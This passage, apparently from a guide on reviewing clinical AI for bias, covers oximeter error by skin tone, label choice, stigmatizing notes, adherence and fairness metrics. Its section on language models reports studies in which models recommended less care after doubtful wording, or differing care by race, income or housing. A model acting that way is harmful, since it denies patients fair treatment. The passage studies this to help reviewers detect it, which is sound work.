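*Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) defines this as a reading of at least 90% when the arterial value is below 90%. It occurred in 6.6% of observations of people with light skin, 6.2% for medium skin and 18.9% for dark skin. On average, the readings agreed acceptably with the arterial values, so a device can pass an overall accuracy check and still fail one group. The rate was no higher for medium skin than for light skin, which is a good reason to measure skin tone instead of relying on race.

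Many earlier studies had to rely on race alone. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* covered 87,971 patients in five databases and found that hidden hypoxemia was associated with both organ dysfunction and death. A later systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that the condition is likely more common in Black patients than in White patients, but found too little evidence for firm conclusions about differences in clinical harm.

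The error can carry over into any score that uses the reading. One example is the ROX index, which doctors can use to judge whether a patient on high-flow oxygen will need a ventilator. Pearce, Nemati and colleagues (2025), in *Can we predict the future of respiratory failure prediction?*, give the formula as

(oxygen saturation ÷ fraction of oxygen in the air supplied) ÷ breaths per minute.

After 12 hours of treatment, a score above 4.88 indicates a lower risk. Suppose two patients each have an arterial saturation of 88%, receive 60% oxygen and take 31 breaths a minute. The oximeter reads 88% for one and 92% for the other. Their scores are 4.73 and 4.95, so only the second patient counts as lower risk, although the two are equally ill.

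Developers may also use the pulse oximeter reading to define the label, for example by counting anyone below 90% as having low oxygen. The same error then affects both the input and the label. A patient with hidden hypoxemia gets a low risk score and is labeled healthy, so the model appears to be correct. Arterial blood tests could reveal the mistake, but only for patients whose doctors ordered them.

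Direct evidence on how much this harms models is limited. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* compares models that estimate arterial oxygen from oximeter readings. The neural network's typical error was about 5% larger for Black patients than for White patients (88.7 vs. 84.6). The comparison doesn't separate oximeter error from other differences between the two groups.

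Pearce and colleagues suggest measuring skin pigment with a spectrophotometer and adjusting readings where necessary. They also mention correction factors for groups at risk. Measuring pigment seems better, because correcting by race would repeat the approach of the old kidney equation.

The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) 2013 guidance on pulse oximeters remains in place until the agency finalizes a new version. The January 2025 proposal, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, recommends that manufacturers classify study participants' skin tone with both the Monk Skin Tone scale, which is visual, and an objective method, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The proposal is non-binding, and the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page still listed it as a draft in June 2026. Even once finalized, the recommendations will apply to devices that manufacturers submit for review,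 so hospitals may keep using their existing oximeters for years.

### Time, space and willingness to change

There is less evidence on three other checklist items: appointment length, physical space and willingness to change. None of the studies above measured how these affect a model. Pearce and colleagues convened a panel of respiratory failure experts. Some of the panel's observations are relevant, but they are opinions about intensive care.

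**Time.** The experts said that even experienced clinicians make incomplete assessments when they have little time at the bedside, particularly at night or when there are many patients. A patient's decline might then go unrecorded until the morning shift arrives. Short clinic appointments could also leave gaps in the record if doctors enter only the main complaint. A reviewer could compare the number of diagnoses recorded per visit for similar patients with 10-minute and 30-minute appointments.

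Some hospitals move patients to intensive care for high-flow oxygen, while others can provide it in an intermediate unit. If the label is "transferred to intensive care," two equally ill patients can have different labels because their hospitals have different units. The experts thought these differences reflected local habit more than evidence.

**Willingness to change.** Pearce and colleagues note that intensive care doctors have been hesitant to use AI models. If only some wards act on a model's warnings, later records will mix patients who were treated early with patients who weren't, and the reviewer will need to know which wards acted on the warnings. Hospitals also differ in when they put a patient on a ventilator, so a model trained at one may do poorly at another.

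### Which hospitals check their models

A developer can't know the habits of every hospital that buys a model, so hospitals need to test models on their own patients. Wei Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report surveys of US hospitals for the federal health technology office. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models linked to their electronic records. Of those, 57% had checked all or most of their models for bias with local data, up from 44% in 2023, and another 17% had checked some or a few. 21% didn't know, which leaves about 5% that said they had checked none.

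The breakdown by type of hospital appears to count only those that checked all or most of their models:

| Type of hospital | Used predictive models, 2024 | Of those, checked all or most for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 31% |
| Part of a hospital system | 86% | 62% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 43% |
| Nonprofit | 80% | 55% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% |
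| Customers of the leading record vendor | 90% | 64% |
| Customers of other record vendors | 50% | 45% |

Independent hospitals check their predictive models least, but they also use fewer of them. Multiplying the two columns suggests that about 26% of all independent hospitals use predictive models without having checked most of them, compared with about 33% of system hospitals, so the problem isn't limited to hospitals with few resources.

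News reports on the 2023 data were bleaker. Healthcare Dive reported that fewer than half of hospitals were evaluating their models for bias, based on a *Health Affairs* study with the same 44% figure. That figure seems to leave out the 29% that had checked some or a few. The study also found that hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were more likely to check. Hospitals were also more likely to evaluate models that predict inpatients' risk than models for outpatient follow-up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

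Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, usually through one senior person, and only 51% responded in 2024. The survey's example of a bias check was comparing false positive rates across groups. That comparison can mislead when the groups' real risks differ, and it can't detect disease that nobody tested for, because it relies on the same labels. A hospital could truthfully report checking every model and still have missed most of the problems described above.

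### What to ask the hospital

People who run the scanners, laboratory and wards can answer most of these questions:

- Which machines and settings produced the data, and did some groups of patients get different ones?
- What did developers enter as the label when nobody ordered the test?
- Does the label record an illness, or a decision that depends on local practice?
- Does the model use the time or urgency of an order?
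- Do the results hold within each hospital and each X-ray view?
- Who is responsible for testing the model on this hospital's own patients?

The reviewer should also request a table of how often staff measured each thing, with a column for each group and one for "unknown." Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, offer a useful pattern. They examined how measurement of lactate, a blood test used in sepsis, varied with sex, language and race in intensive care. A basic version needs only a few rows:

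| Measurement | Frequency to report for each group | Compare patients with similar |
|---|---|---|
| The test that defines the label | Patients tested per 100 visits | Age, sex, complaint and urgency |
| Repeated blood tests, such as lactate | Tests per patient per day, and hours to the first test | Illness severity and length of stay |
| Oximeter readings | Readings per patient per day | Ward and level of oxygen support |
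| Arterial blood tests | Patients tested per 100 with an oximeter reading | Oximeter reading and level of oxygen support |
| Chest X-rays | Images per patient, and share taken at the bedside | Ward and illness severity |

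## Individual: when language, money, discrimination and biology are confused

Almost everything in a medical record is attached to one person. If a pharmacy runs out of a drug, the record may show only that the patient didn't collect it. If a clinic has no interpreter, the doctor may write that the patient gave a poor account of the illness. Because circumstances can look like a patient's traits or choices, the individual level is the easiest to misread. Of the eight items at this level, only biological and genetic factors clearly describe the body, and even medication adherence depends on money, clear instructions and supply.

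Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and blame circumstances for something physical. This seems to have happened with knee pain.

### Knee pain and the choice of label

Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee, in which the joint deteriorates, report more pain than White patients, even when their X-rays show the same grade of damage. Earlier research therefore pointed to causes outside the knee, such as stress or social isolation. But doctors grade the damage from 0 to 4 on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in White British populations, and the grade could have missed some painful damage.

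To test this, researchers at four American universities used X-rays and pain questionnaires from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained an image model to predict the pain patients reported in each knee, then tested it on 1,295 people whose X-rays they had not used to train it. They measured the difference between two groups' average pain scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

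| People compared | Gap between Black and other patients | Gap by income (below or above $50,000) | Gap by education (without or with a college degree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.6 points | 4.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Same X-ray grade | 9.7 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Same model score | 6.1 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the model's score accounted for 43%. The model had no information about stress or isolation, so any pain it predicted had to correspond to something visible in the X-ray.

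The model could have been detecting race. Models can identify a patient's race from chest X-rays, and might be able to do so from knee X-rays. A model could then predict more pain for Black patients without detecting any damage, and this alone would shrink the gap. The researchers found that the model also predicted pain better than the standard grade did within racial groups. They then trained a version on data with no Black patients, so it could not learn a link between Black race and pain. It still reduced the gap by about a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Versions trained on equally large but diverse sets reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grade did, on average. That further improvement might come from signs of damage that are more common in Black patients, or partly from recognizing race.

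The choice of label made the discovery possible. If the researchers had trained the model to reproduce radiologists' grades, it would have learned to ignore whatever the grades leave out, and it would have appeared accurate when tested against more grades. Reviewers should therefore ask whose judgment the label records.

A patient's report of pain isn't necessarily the best label, since pain can have causes outside the knee. The model explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Its results are much better evidence about the difference in pain between groups than about how much pain one patient feels.

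The grade also affects treatment. Black patients in the data had 22% lower odds of knee surgery and about twice the odds of taking opioids. In a simulation, the researchers counted a knee as potentially eligible for surgery if it had both severe pain and severe damage. Replacing the grade with the model's score raised the potentially eligible share of Black patients' knees from 11% to 22%, although the total number of knees with "severe" damage stayed the same. The researchers did not test whether surgery would help these patients, and they couldn't determine which features of the knee the model used.

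### Doubt and blame in clinical notes

Records rarely have a field for discrimination, but it can affect how clinicians write about patients. In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million notes from one health system in the mid-Atlantic United States. They looked for words that cast doubt on a patient's honesty, such as "claims" and "insists," or competence, such as "poor historian" (someone who gives an unreliable medical history).

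Only 0.82% of notes contained such words. Notes about Black patients had 29% higher odds of containing them than notes about White patients, after adjustment for factors such as age, insurance, department, addiction and severe mental illness. They also had 18% lower odds of containing a description of the patient as a good historian. But accusations of drug-seeking were less common in notes about Black patients, and expressions of doubt were less common in notes about Asian patients than in notes about White patients.

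Other studies counted a wider range of words. In *Negative Patient Descriptors*, a study of a Chicago medical center, 11.3% of Black patients and 3.9% of White patients had at least one negative description in their notes, before adjustment. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* reports that notes about Black patients with diabetes were more likely to include "refused" and "noncompliance." *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* reports that maternity patients with public insurance or no insurance were more likely to have negative descriptions in their notes.

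Race is only one of the reasons that negative words appear in patients' notes. In *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026) studied people with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain, which doctors often treat with opioids. Negative words appeared in 15% of notes about these patients and 14% of notes about people with opioid use disorder who did not have sickle cell disease. The share was 7% for Black patients without sickle cell disease and 3% for non-Black patients with none of the diagnoses in the study. Across the whole sample, the effect of opioid use disorder was about 1.4 times that of being Black.

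These studies count words, so they can't show whether a particular word was unfair. Sometimes a patient does refuse a treatment. But a model can learn from the word without data on what staff offered or why the patient declined.

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how such wording affects nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Clinical experts wrote neutral descriptions of patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia (a condition of widespread pain). They then substituted up to 21 phrases that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, while keeping the vital signs and laboratory results the same. In one neutral version, a man can't take his medicine consistently because he has difficulty getting to the pharmacy. The altered version calls him "noncompliant" and puts quotation marks around his "trouble" getting there.

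The nine models chose among four treatment plans. All of them tended to choose less intensive care after reading the altered notes, and even one altered sentence affected their choices. Expressions of doubt had the largest effect. The change was greatest for fibromyalgia, perhaps because no laboratory test can confirm the patient's account.

Part of this effect may reflect differences in the information given. One pair of phrases describes a movement test as either limited by discomfort or showing "poor effort," which are different clinical observations. More intensive care also isn't always better. For sickle cell pain, the highest-scoring option was a large dose of a strong opioid. The experiment is still good evidence that a clinician's interpretation can influence a model as if it were a medical fact.

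For each condition, Huang and colleagues also tried to correct the most affected model. Letting it reason for longer reduced the effect but did not remove it. Asking the model to first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well, so hospitals shouldn't assume that a model can clean up its own input.

### Adherence and affordability

"Nonadherent" means that a patient did not follow a treatment plan. It doesn't say why. *Recurrent diabetic ketoacidosis* describes interviews with 164 patients who had a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that occurs when the body lacks insulin. For 68% of them, the main cause was that they had stopped taking insulin. They gave these reasons:

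| Reason for stopping insulin | Share of those who stopped |
|---|---|
| "Just stopped," with no clear reason | 34% |
| Lacked money to buy it | 26% |
| Felt too sick to take it | 17% |
| Supply lost or stolen, or patient away from it | 15% |
| Taking less to make the supply last | 8% |

If a dataset marks all these people as nonadherent, a model can't distinguish a person who chose to stop from one who couldn't pay. A hospital might then send reminders to people who need cheaper insulin. Most of these patients were uninsured, so cost probably mattered more for them than for patients in general.

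Cost still often keeps people from taking medication as prescribed. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that this had happened to 43% of them at some point in the previous year. This included 27% who had left a prescription unfilled and 19% who had cut pills in half or skipped doses.

Insurance doesn't always prevent such gaps. *Diabetic Ketoacidosis From Health Insurance-Requested Non-medical Switching* (Can, Yeakley and Zhang, 2026) describes a 20-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes and a Medicaid plan. Shortly before the new year, the plan announced that it would stop covering both her long-acting and her rapid-acting insulin.

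1. Her clinic sent new prescriptions to the pharmacy electronically, without a visit to explain them.
2. She didn't recognize the new long-acting insulin's brand name and thought it was the rapid-acting one. She took it before meals, along with her old long-acting insulin.
3. Other members of the plan switched at the same time, and the new insulin ran out locally.
4. She didn't collect any rapid-acting insulin, because she thought she already had it.
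5. In late March 2021 she arrived at the hospital with very high blood sugar and ketoacidosis, and spent three days in intensive care.

Afterwards, the plan covered her original insulins again. In a pharmacy dataset, the uncollected prescriptions could easily make it look as if a young woman was neglecting her diabetes. The causes were a coverage rule, a shortage, a clinic's decision not to schedule a visit and an unfamiliar name, which together span all four levels of the checklist. A reviewer who read only the adherence field could miss all of them, though we can't tell from a single case how often this happens.

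The reason for stopping a drug is often missing from the data. *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* notes that staff rarely record it as a code. If they record it at all, they usually write it in the free text of a note. American doctors can record social needs with diagnosis codes, but *Analyzing pediatric department documentation of patient social needs with ICD-10 Z-codes* points out that the codes bring no separate payment, which gives busy staff little reason to enter them.

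Doctors may also underestimate cost as a barrier to taking medication. In the interviews reviewed in *Type 2 diabetes patients' and providers' differing perspectives on medication nonadherence*, patients widely named it, while their clinicians commonly did not. *Physician Attitudes Embedded Within Electronic Medical Records* found that when doctors do give a social reason in their notes, cost and insurance are the most frequent. A reviewer should therefore search the notes for a reason, but not treat the absence of one as evidence that the patient could pay.

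Even a numerical measure of adherence may be weak evidence of behavior. In *Racial and ethnic disparities in statin adherence*, Escobar, Azizi and colleagues (2025) studied 17,029 people in the All of Us research program who were prescribed statins, which lower cholesterol. They calculated the share of days in a year for which each person had a recorded supply. The median was 74% for White participants, 49% for Black participants and 25% for Hispanic participants.

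Those medians correspond to 270, 180 and 90 days, or three, two and one 90-day prescriptions. The measure is therefore very sensitive to how many prescriptions reach the database. Someone who got later prescriptions from a clinic outside the program would look nonadherent even if they took a pill every day. Escobar and colleagues also excluded 46,119 of the 69,529 people with statin prescriptions because the records lacked a usable number of days.

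Among Black survey respondents, those with financial barriers had 31% lower odds of adequate adherence (a supply for at least 80% of days). Among White respondents, the barriers associated with low adherence included trouble getting consistent healthcare. Among Hispanic respondents, anxiety about providers seemed to matter a great deal, but the survey included only 392 of them and the estimate is very imprecise. The results suggest that the same low adherence figure can have different causes in different groups. They are weak evidence about which cause belongs to which group, because the researchers selected the factors for each group separately.

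### Language and literacy

Patients who speak a different language from their doctor may give a shorter history, so their records may contain fewer symptoms. This form of measurement bias can also affect labels. Suppose developers train a model to detect dementia from brain scans, using a low score on an English memory test as the label. Some people will score low because English is their second language. The model may then learn to treat scan features that are common among immigrants as signs of dementia.

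The evidence on whether a patient's language affects clinicians' wording is mixed. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found no association between stigmatizing wording and preferred language among patients with diabetes. Beach and colleagues found that the odds of a clinician questioning the patient's competence in giving a medical history were 16% lower in notes about Hispanic patients than in notes about White patients, but 20% higher after full adjustment.

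Age probably explains much of this reversal. The average age in notes about Hispanic patients was about 40, compared with 57 for White patients, and older people are more likely to have memory problems that make a history unreliable. About 41% of the notes about Hispanic patients involved an interpreter, and the researchers also adjusted for this. But that adjustment may hide the effect a reviewer wants to find if doctors write "poor historian" when a language barrier keeps them from understanding a patient. Comparing visits with and without an interpreter among patients who need one would be more useful.

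Literacy here includes understanding a treatment plan. The woman with ketoacidosis had learned to manage her diabetes with her old insulins, but nobody had taught her the new names. A record of past diabetes education would not have revealed the problem.

### When a biological explanation is warranted

In the 19th century, doctors claimed that a disease called "drapetomania" caused enslaved people to run away. Bennett and colleagues cite this claim as an example of how medical language can make injustice seem natural. A more recent case is a calculator that estimated a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after a previous cesarean. According to Were, it lowered the estimate for Black and Hispanic women, which discouraged them from attempting labor and made another cesarean more likely.

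Reviewers who know this history may hesitate to accept any biological explanation. But rejecting all of them would also harm patients, as the knee study suggests. A better approach is to ask for specific evidence:

- Someone has measured the biological factor itself, such as a gene variant or a hormone level. Race is not a substitute because, as Were points out, it doesn't correspond to discrete genetic categories.
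- There is a plausible route from that factor to the model's inputs or label, and somebody can test it.
- The association holds among people of the same race, and among people with similar incomes, insurance and access to care.
- The difference between groups shrinks when the analysis accounts for the factor.

Sickle cell disease meets this standard easily. A blood test identifies the abnormal hemoglobin, and researchers understand how it deforms red blood cells and causes pain in people of any race. In the Chicago data, 240 of the 243 patients with the disease were Black, but those 240 made up only about 2% of the Black patients. So even where race and a genetic disease are closely associated, race is a poor way to tell who has the disease.

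The knee model meets only part of the standard. Its score predicts pain within racial groups and accounts for some of the gap in pain between them, which is a good reason to look for overlooked damage. But nobody yet knows which features the model uses or how they cause pain.

Finding a physical cause for a patient's pain doesn't explain how that cause arose. Years of heavy work or delayed treatment could cause knee damage visible on an X-ray. Reviewers should therefore ask separately what is causing the pain and what led to it, as with bone density and race.

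Social explanations need comparable evidence, as the collarbone finding showed. If a panel suspects that cost explains missed doses, it should look for evidence in prices, coverage changes or what patients themselves report, then check whether the association weakens among people who could afford the drug.

### Language models and the words in the prompt

Developers of a conventional model choose its input fields. With a language model, a doctor may paste in an entire note that mentions the patient's housing, job, partner and reputation among staff. Any of these details can affect the answer, even if nobody intended them to.

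In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's social description but kept the clinical details the same. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes the results from more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other patients. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients.

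The bias included unnecessary care for disadvantaged patients as well as missed care. Unnecessary procedures carry risks, and an unneeded psychiatric assessment can delay treatment for a physical illness. A reviewer who counts only missed care would overlook these harms.

Some social details should change a recommendation. A doctor prescribing insulin should consider whether the patient has a refrigerator. Being unhoused might justify a longer hospital stay, but it doesn't make a heart attack easier or harder to detect on a test. Before changing the descriptions in a prompt, a panel should write down which recommendations ought to change and why. Omar and colleagues found differences that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported.

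Chinese models have similar problems. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan and found that their outputs differed by patients' sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, with fewer differences by education. For example, Qwen more often suggested transferring uninsured patients and estimated that women needed less pain medication.

A model can also learn false beliefs from its training text. *Same child, different risk* (2026) describes an earlier test in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about race. Removing a patient's race from the prompt wouldn't correct such beliefs, but it might make them less likely to affect the answer.

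More recent results suggest that a clinician's wording may matter more than a patient's stated identity. Huang and colleagues varied the tone of their cases as well as the patients' names, ages, genders and, except in the sickle cell cases, races. The patient details had far smaller effects than the stigmatizing language. This might mean that newer models respond less to stated race or sex than the ones Omar and colleagues tested. The experiments aren't directly comparable, though, because Huang and colleagues used four conditions rather than 1,000 emergency cases and did not systematically vary income or housing.

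The difference still matters for testing. A hospital could change "Black" to "White" in its prompts, see almost no effect, and conclude that a model is fair. The same model might recommend less care whenever a clinician expresses doubt in a note, which happens more often in notes about Black patients. How much this affects a whole group depends on how often such wording appears in the model's input. It is rare in individual notes, but when a model summarizes years of records, one instance can be enough to affect its output.

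### Questions to ask about an entry

Someone who knows the patients' lives, such as a patient advocate, a pharmacist or an interpreter, can often suggest explanations that the data team wouldn't consider. The panel can start with the entry that influences the model and work back to the event that led to it.

| Entry or finding | What to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| "Nonadherent," or an uncollected prescription | Could the patient afford the drug, and was it covered and in stock? | Pharmacy claims, coverage lists with dates, shortage notices, free-text notes |
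| A low adherence score | Does the database include prescriptions from other clinics? | The formula for the score, and pharmacy records from outside the system |
| "Refused" | What did staff offer, and did the patient give a reason? | Consent forms, nursing notes, interviews with patients |
| "Poor historian," or a low score on a questionnaire | Which language did staff use, and was an interpreter present? | Interpreter logs and the language of each test |
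| Pain that seems too severe for the test result | Who developed the grading scale, and on which patients? | The original validation study, and patients' own pain reports |
| Unexplained swings in blood sugar | Did the patient have enough food throughout the month? | Food security surveys and the dates of benefit payments |
| An unusual or poor-quality image | Could the patient hold the position, and did staff explain it? | Technicians' notes and records of limited mobility |
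| A difference by race | Which measured biological or social factor might explain it? | Laboratory, genetic, income and neighborhood data |
| A language model's recommendation | Which words change it when the clinical facts stay the same? | Paired prompts that differ in one detail |

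## Testing a suspicion against the data

After going through all four levels, a panel has a list of suspicions, for example that a model misses disease in Medicaid patients because their records contain little data. Each suspicion needs a test that could prove it wrong. As the collarbone finding showed, the panel should first write down which group it expects the model to perform worse for, and on which measure.

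Sensitivity and similar measures compare a model's predictions with its labels, so they can't be more reliable than the labels. Reviewers should therefore check measurement rates and labels before they compare accuracy.

### Measurement rates and more direct labels

The first test needs only a count for each group:

measurement rate = patients with a recorded value ÷ all patients in the group

Reviewers should compare testing rates among similar patients by dividing one group's rate by the other's. For the Boston blood cultures, the rate for Black patients divided by the rate for White patients was 0.92. A ratio well below 1 means a "no infection" label is less reliable in the group with fewer tests. If the ratio is close to 1, missing tests probably can't explain a large gap in the model's performance.

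The field that records a patient's group can also be missing. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used 371,858 X-rays from the Boston hospital. About 100,000 had no race or insurance type, because the hospital's data included these only for patients admitted to intensive care. The paper's comparisons by race therefore leave out people who only visited the emergency department.

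The second test replaces the label with something closer to the illness, such as a laboratory value or a new reading by specialists. At each score, the reviewer calculates

gap = average illness in group A − average illness in group B

A gap near zero means that the score reflects illness equally well in both groups. If one group is sicker at the same score, the label probably understates that group's illness, as cost did for Black patients. The reviewer then retrains the model on the more direct measure and sees which patients rank higher. The reviewer also has to check how often the new measure is recorded in each group, since it may be missing for the same people.

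For chest X-rays, the labels in the large public datasets come from software that reads radiologists' reports. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, point out that this software is unreliable for the label "no finding." Compared with radiologists' own annotations in the Stanford dataset, it had an F1 score of 0.76. (F1 combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true cases it found; 1 is perfect.)

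They also explain how biased labels can reverse the result of a fairness test. Suppose two groups have 1,000 X-rays each, and 200 in each group show disease. Doctors recorded all 200 in group A but only 150 in group B. A fair model that finds all 200 in each group will seem to raise 50 false alarms in group B and none in group A. An unfair model that misses the same 50 cases the doctors left out will seem to make no errors in either group.

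### Comparing performance by group

If the labels are good enough, the reviewer can compare four measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it within each group | What a worse value in one group would mean |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Of all pairs with one sick and one healthy patient, the share in which the sick patient scores higher (a tie counts half) | The model is worse at telling sick from healthy patients in that group |
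| Sensitivity | Sick patients flagged ÷ all sick patients | The model misses more disease at this threshold |
| False positive rate | Healthy patients flagged ÷ all healthy patients | The model raises more false alarms at this threshold |
| Calibration | Among patients with similar predicted risk, the share who have the disease | The same score corresponds to a different real risk |

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) identifies 63 fairness metrics in 42 papers. Only 19 of the metrics were designed for healthcare. The paper recommends comparing AUC between groups and drawing a calibration plot for each group. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are useful if reported together. The paper advises against comparing overall accuracy or F1, partly because accuracy doesn't distinguish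 a missed disease from a false alarm.

Only one of the 63 metrics measured whether using the model does more good than harm. This is net benefit, calculated separately for each group:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × w

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. The weight w is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a case. It equals t ÷ (1 − t), where t is the lowest predicted risk at which a doctor would act. If t is 10%, w is 1/9, so the benefit of finding one case equals the harm of nine false alarms.

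When nobody trusts the labels, a reviewer can still compare the share of each group that the model flags. But equal shares are the wrong goal if one group really has more disease. Matos and colleagues suggest setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of insisting on equality. That seems right for clinical use, since a developer can produce equality by making the model worse for everyone.

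### The dispute over chest X-rays

The best-known use of these comparisons is the 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. They trained image models on three public datasets with 707,626 chest X-rays from 129,819 patients, then looked at how often the models called sick patients healthy:

underdiagnosis rate = X-rays with disease that the model labels "no finding" ÷ all X-rays with disease

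This is the false positive rate of the "no finding" label. The name is confusing because a false positive here is a missed disease, whereas for a label such as "pneumonia" it is a false alarm.

In the Boston data, the study's only dataset with race and insurance, the models missed disease more often in Black patients, Hispanic patients, patients with Medicaid, female patients and those under 20. The rate was often even higher for people in two of these groups. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for White women. Lotfinia and colleagues later calculated that the rates for four groups defined by race and sex differed by 12.2 percentage points, while chance alone would produce a gap of 2 to 4 points.

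*CheXclusion*, an earlier paper by Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020), found disparities in the same direction. Averaged across labels, sensitivity differed by 23 points between the best- and worst-served racial groups and by 10 points between insurance groups. Sensitivity was lower for Medicaid patients than for the middle insurance group on 10 of 13 labels.

The 2021 study also found that in the groups where the models missed disease more often, they wrongly labeled healthy patients as sick less often. The study argued that random errors would have raised both rates, so the models must be selectively underdiagnosing these groups.

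Bernhardt and colleagues replied that the same pattern has several possible causes. The groups differ in age and in which diseases they have. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of X-rays from women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. A single threshold would likely produce different error rates in such different groups. Developers can correct for these differences by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds. But if doctors had missed more disease in some groups, the labels would be wrong, and someone would have to reread the images.

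They also noticed a contradiction. Trusting the measured gap requires assuming that the test labels are correct. But the test and training images came from the same random split, so the training labels would then be correct too, and the models couldn't have learned underdiagnosis from them.

This shows that the study could not identify the cause of the gap, but the gap may still be real and harmful. In the invented example above, bad labels made a fair model seem to raise extra false alarms in the group that doctors had underdiagnosed. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer false alarms in the disadvantaged groups, so a fair model with biased labels is a poor explanation of their result. Differences in age, disease and threshold are more plausible explanations. Even if the cause can be corrected, the correction would not help a sick patient who has already been sent home because of the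 model's error.

### What 117 models showed

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether such gaps come from how well a model ranks patients or from the threshold. Within each of the two hospitals, they compared the best and worst racial group:

gap = highest group value − lowest group value

This gap is almost never exactly zero, even if a model works equally well for everyone, so they estimated how large it would be by chance. They drew a random sample of patients 1,000 times, keeping all of each patient's images together, and recorded how far each group's value moved from its original value. The highest movement minus the lowest is a gap due to chance. The p-value is

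p = (1 + number of samples with a chance gap at least as large as the real one) ÷ (1 + number of samples)

| Boston hospital, median of 117 models | Gap between racial groups | Gap expected by chance | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 0.118 | 0.038 | 107 |

At Stanford, too, none of the models had a significant gap in AUC, but 54 had a significant gap in false positive rate.

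The zeros in the AUC results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test could have missed a moderate difference in ranking. In Boston, a gap had to reach about 0.08 to count as significant. When the researchers added enough noise to one group's scores to create a typical AUC gap of 0.078, the test detected it only 64% of the time.

The false alarms are easier to interpret as counts. This example is for the Boston patients under 40, with a hypothetical 1,000 X-rays in each group, 100 of which show the finding. The error rates are medians across the models, so they may not exactly match those of any single model.

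| Per 1,000 X-rays | Hispanic patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Findings caught | 50 | 70 |
| Findings missed | 50 | 30 |
| False alarms | 117 | 252 |
| Share of flagged X-rays that show the finding | 30% | 22% |

The models catch 20 more findings in the White group and raise 135 more false alarms, or about seven false alarms for each extra finding. If missing a finding is worse than seven false alarms, the White group benefits more from the models. That is surely the case for a collapsed lung but may not be for a minor finding.

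Net benefit leads to the same conclusion. When w is 1/9, it is equivalent to 37 findings per 1,000 X-rays for Hispanic patients and 42 for White patients. When w is 1/4, it falls to 21 and 7, respectively.

The Hispanic group had the lowest false positive rate in 89 of the 117 Boston models and the lowest sensitivity in 61. At Stanford, where the test data had no Hispanic patients, Black patients had the lowest sensitivity in 69 models. These results are consistent with the underdiagnosis reported in 2021, although the differences in sensitivity were not statistically significant at either hospital. The newer study suggests that much of the problem comes from using one threshold for groups whose scores differ, and less of it from how well the models recognize disease.

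### Comparing patients of the same age

Within hospitals, the false positive rate differed significantly between insurance groups in 116 of the 117 models. But patients aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the Medicare X-rays and 28% of the Medicaid ones. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients in the same age band, the difference was significant in only 18 models.

Age alone can create the whole gap in false alarms between insurance groups. Suppose a model raises false alarms on 30% of healthy X-rays from people aged 60 or over and 10% of those from younger people, regardless of insurance.

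| Per 1,000 healthy X-rays | Medicare | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| From patients aged 60 or over | 810 | 280 |
| False alarms among them | 243 | 84 |
| From younger patients | 190 | 720 |
| False alarms among them | 19 | 72 |
| All false alarms | 262 | 156 |

The Medicare group has 106 more false alarms, although insurance makes no difference at either age.

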